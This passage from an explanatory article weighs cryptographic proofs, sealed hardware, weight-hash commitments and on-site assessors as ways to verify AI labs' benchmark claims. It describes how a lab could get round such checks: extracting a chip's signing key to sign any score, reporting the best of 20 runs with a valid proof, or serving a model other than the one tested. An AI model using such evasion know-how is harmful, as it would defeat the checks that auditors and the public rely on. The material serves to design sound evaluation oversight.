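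Such a system could have helped when ARC Prize and Anthropic disagreed over data retention for Fable 5, because ARC Prize could have tested the model without its test questions reaching Anthropic's records. But Anthropic would have had to stop monitoring during the test or put the monitor inside the sealed area too.

The proof is less secure if the lab owns the machine, because physical access to the chip gives the lab more ways to attack it than a remote attacker would have. A lab that extracted the signing key could sign any score it liked. Running the test in a data centre that belongs to neither party would reduce this risk, but the lab would then have to send its model weights, its most valuable file, off-site in encrypted form.

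### Which failures each method catches

A proof or an attestation does not protect against a model having trained on public test questions, because a memorised answer is still a genuine output of the model. If a lab publishes a hash of the model's weights before an auditor writes new questions, the model cannot have trained on those questions. Sealed hardware lets the auditor reuse secret questions without exposing them. For old public benchmarks, an assessor inside the lab has the advantage of possibly being able to search the training data for the questions. OpenAI says it gives its assessors training data where the evaluation needs it.

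Commitments work best against a lab that sells a different model from the one it tested. They can also raise false alarms, since any small update changes the hash, even one customers would never notice. A matching hash can also be misleading. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have identical hashes, although Fable 5's classifiers blocked most biology requests at launch. The hash would describe the service only if the lab committed to the classifiers and routing rules as well as the weights.

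Selective reporting is harder to prevent. Suppose a model's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points. A lab that runs the benchmark 20 times and publishes the best result can expect to report a score almost 4 points above the model's average, and it could attach a valid zero-knowledge proof to that run. To stop this, an auditor could choose the random numbers that the model uses, so that only one run counts, or keep the questions in sealed hardware that permits a single attempt. An assessor with full access to the lab's logs could count the runs, and could also find the failed attempts behind a published mathematical proof. Cryptographic methods could reveal those attempts only if the lab had committed from the start to recording every one.

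Zero-knowledge proofs are too expensive for the largest models, while secure hardware adds little to the price of a test. Outside assessors working in the lab don't pay for computing because the lab supplies it, but the lab then decides how much they get.
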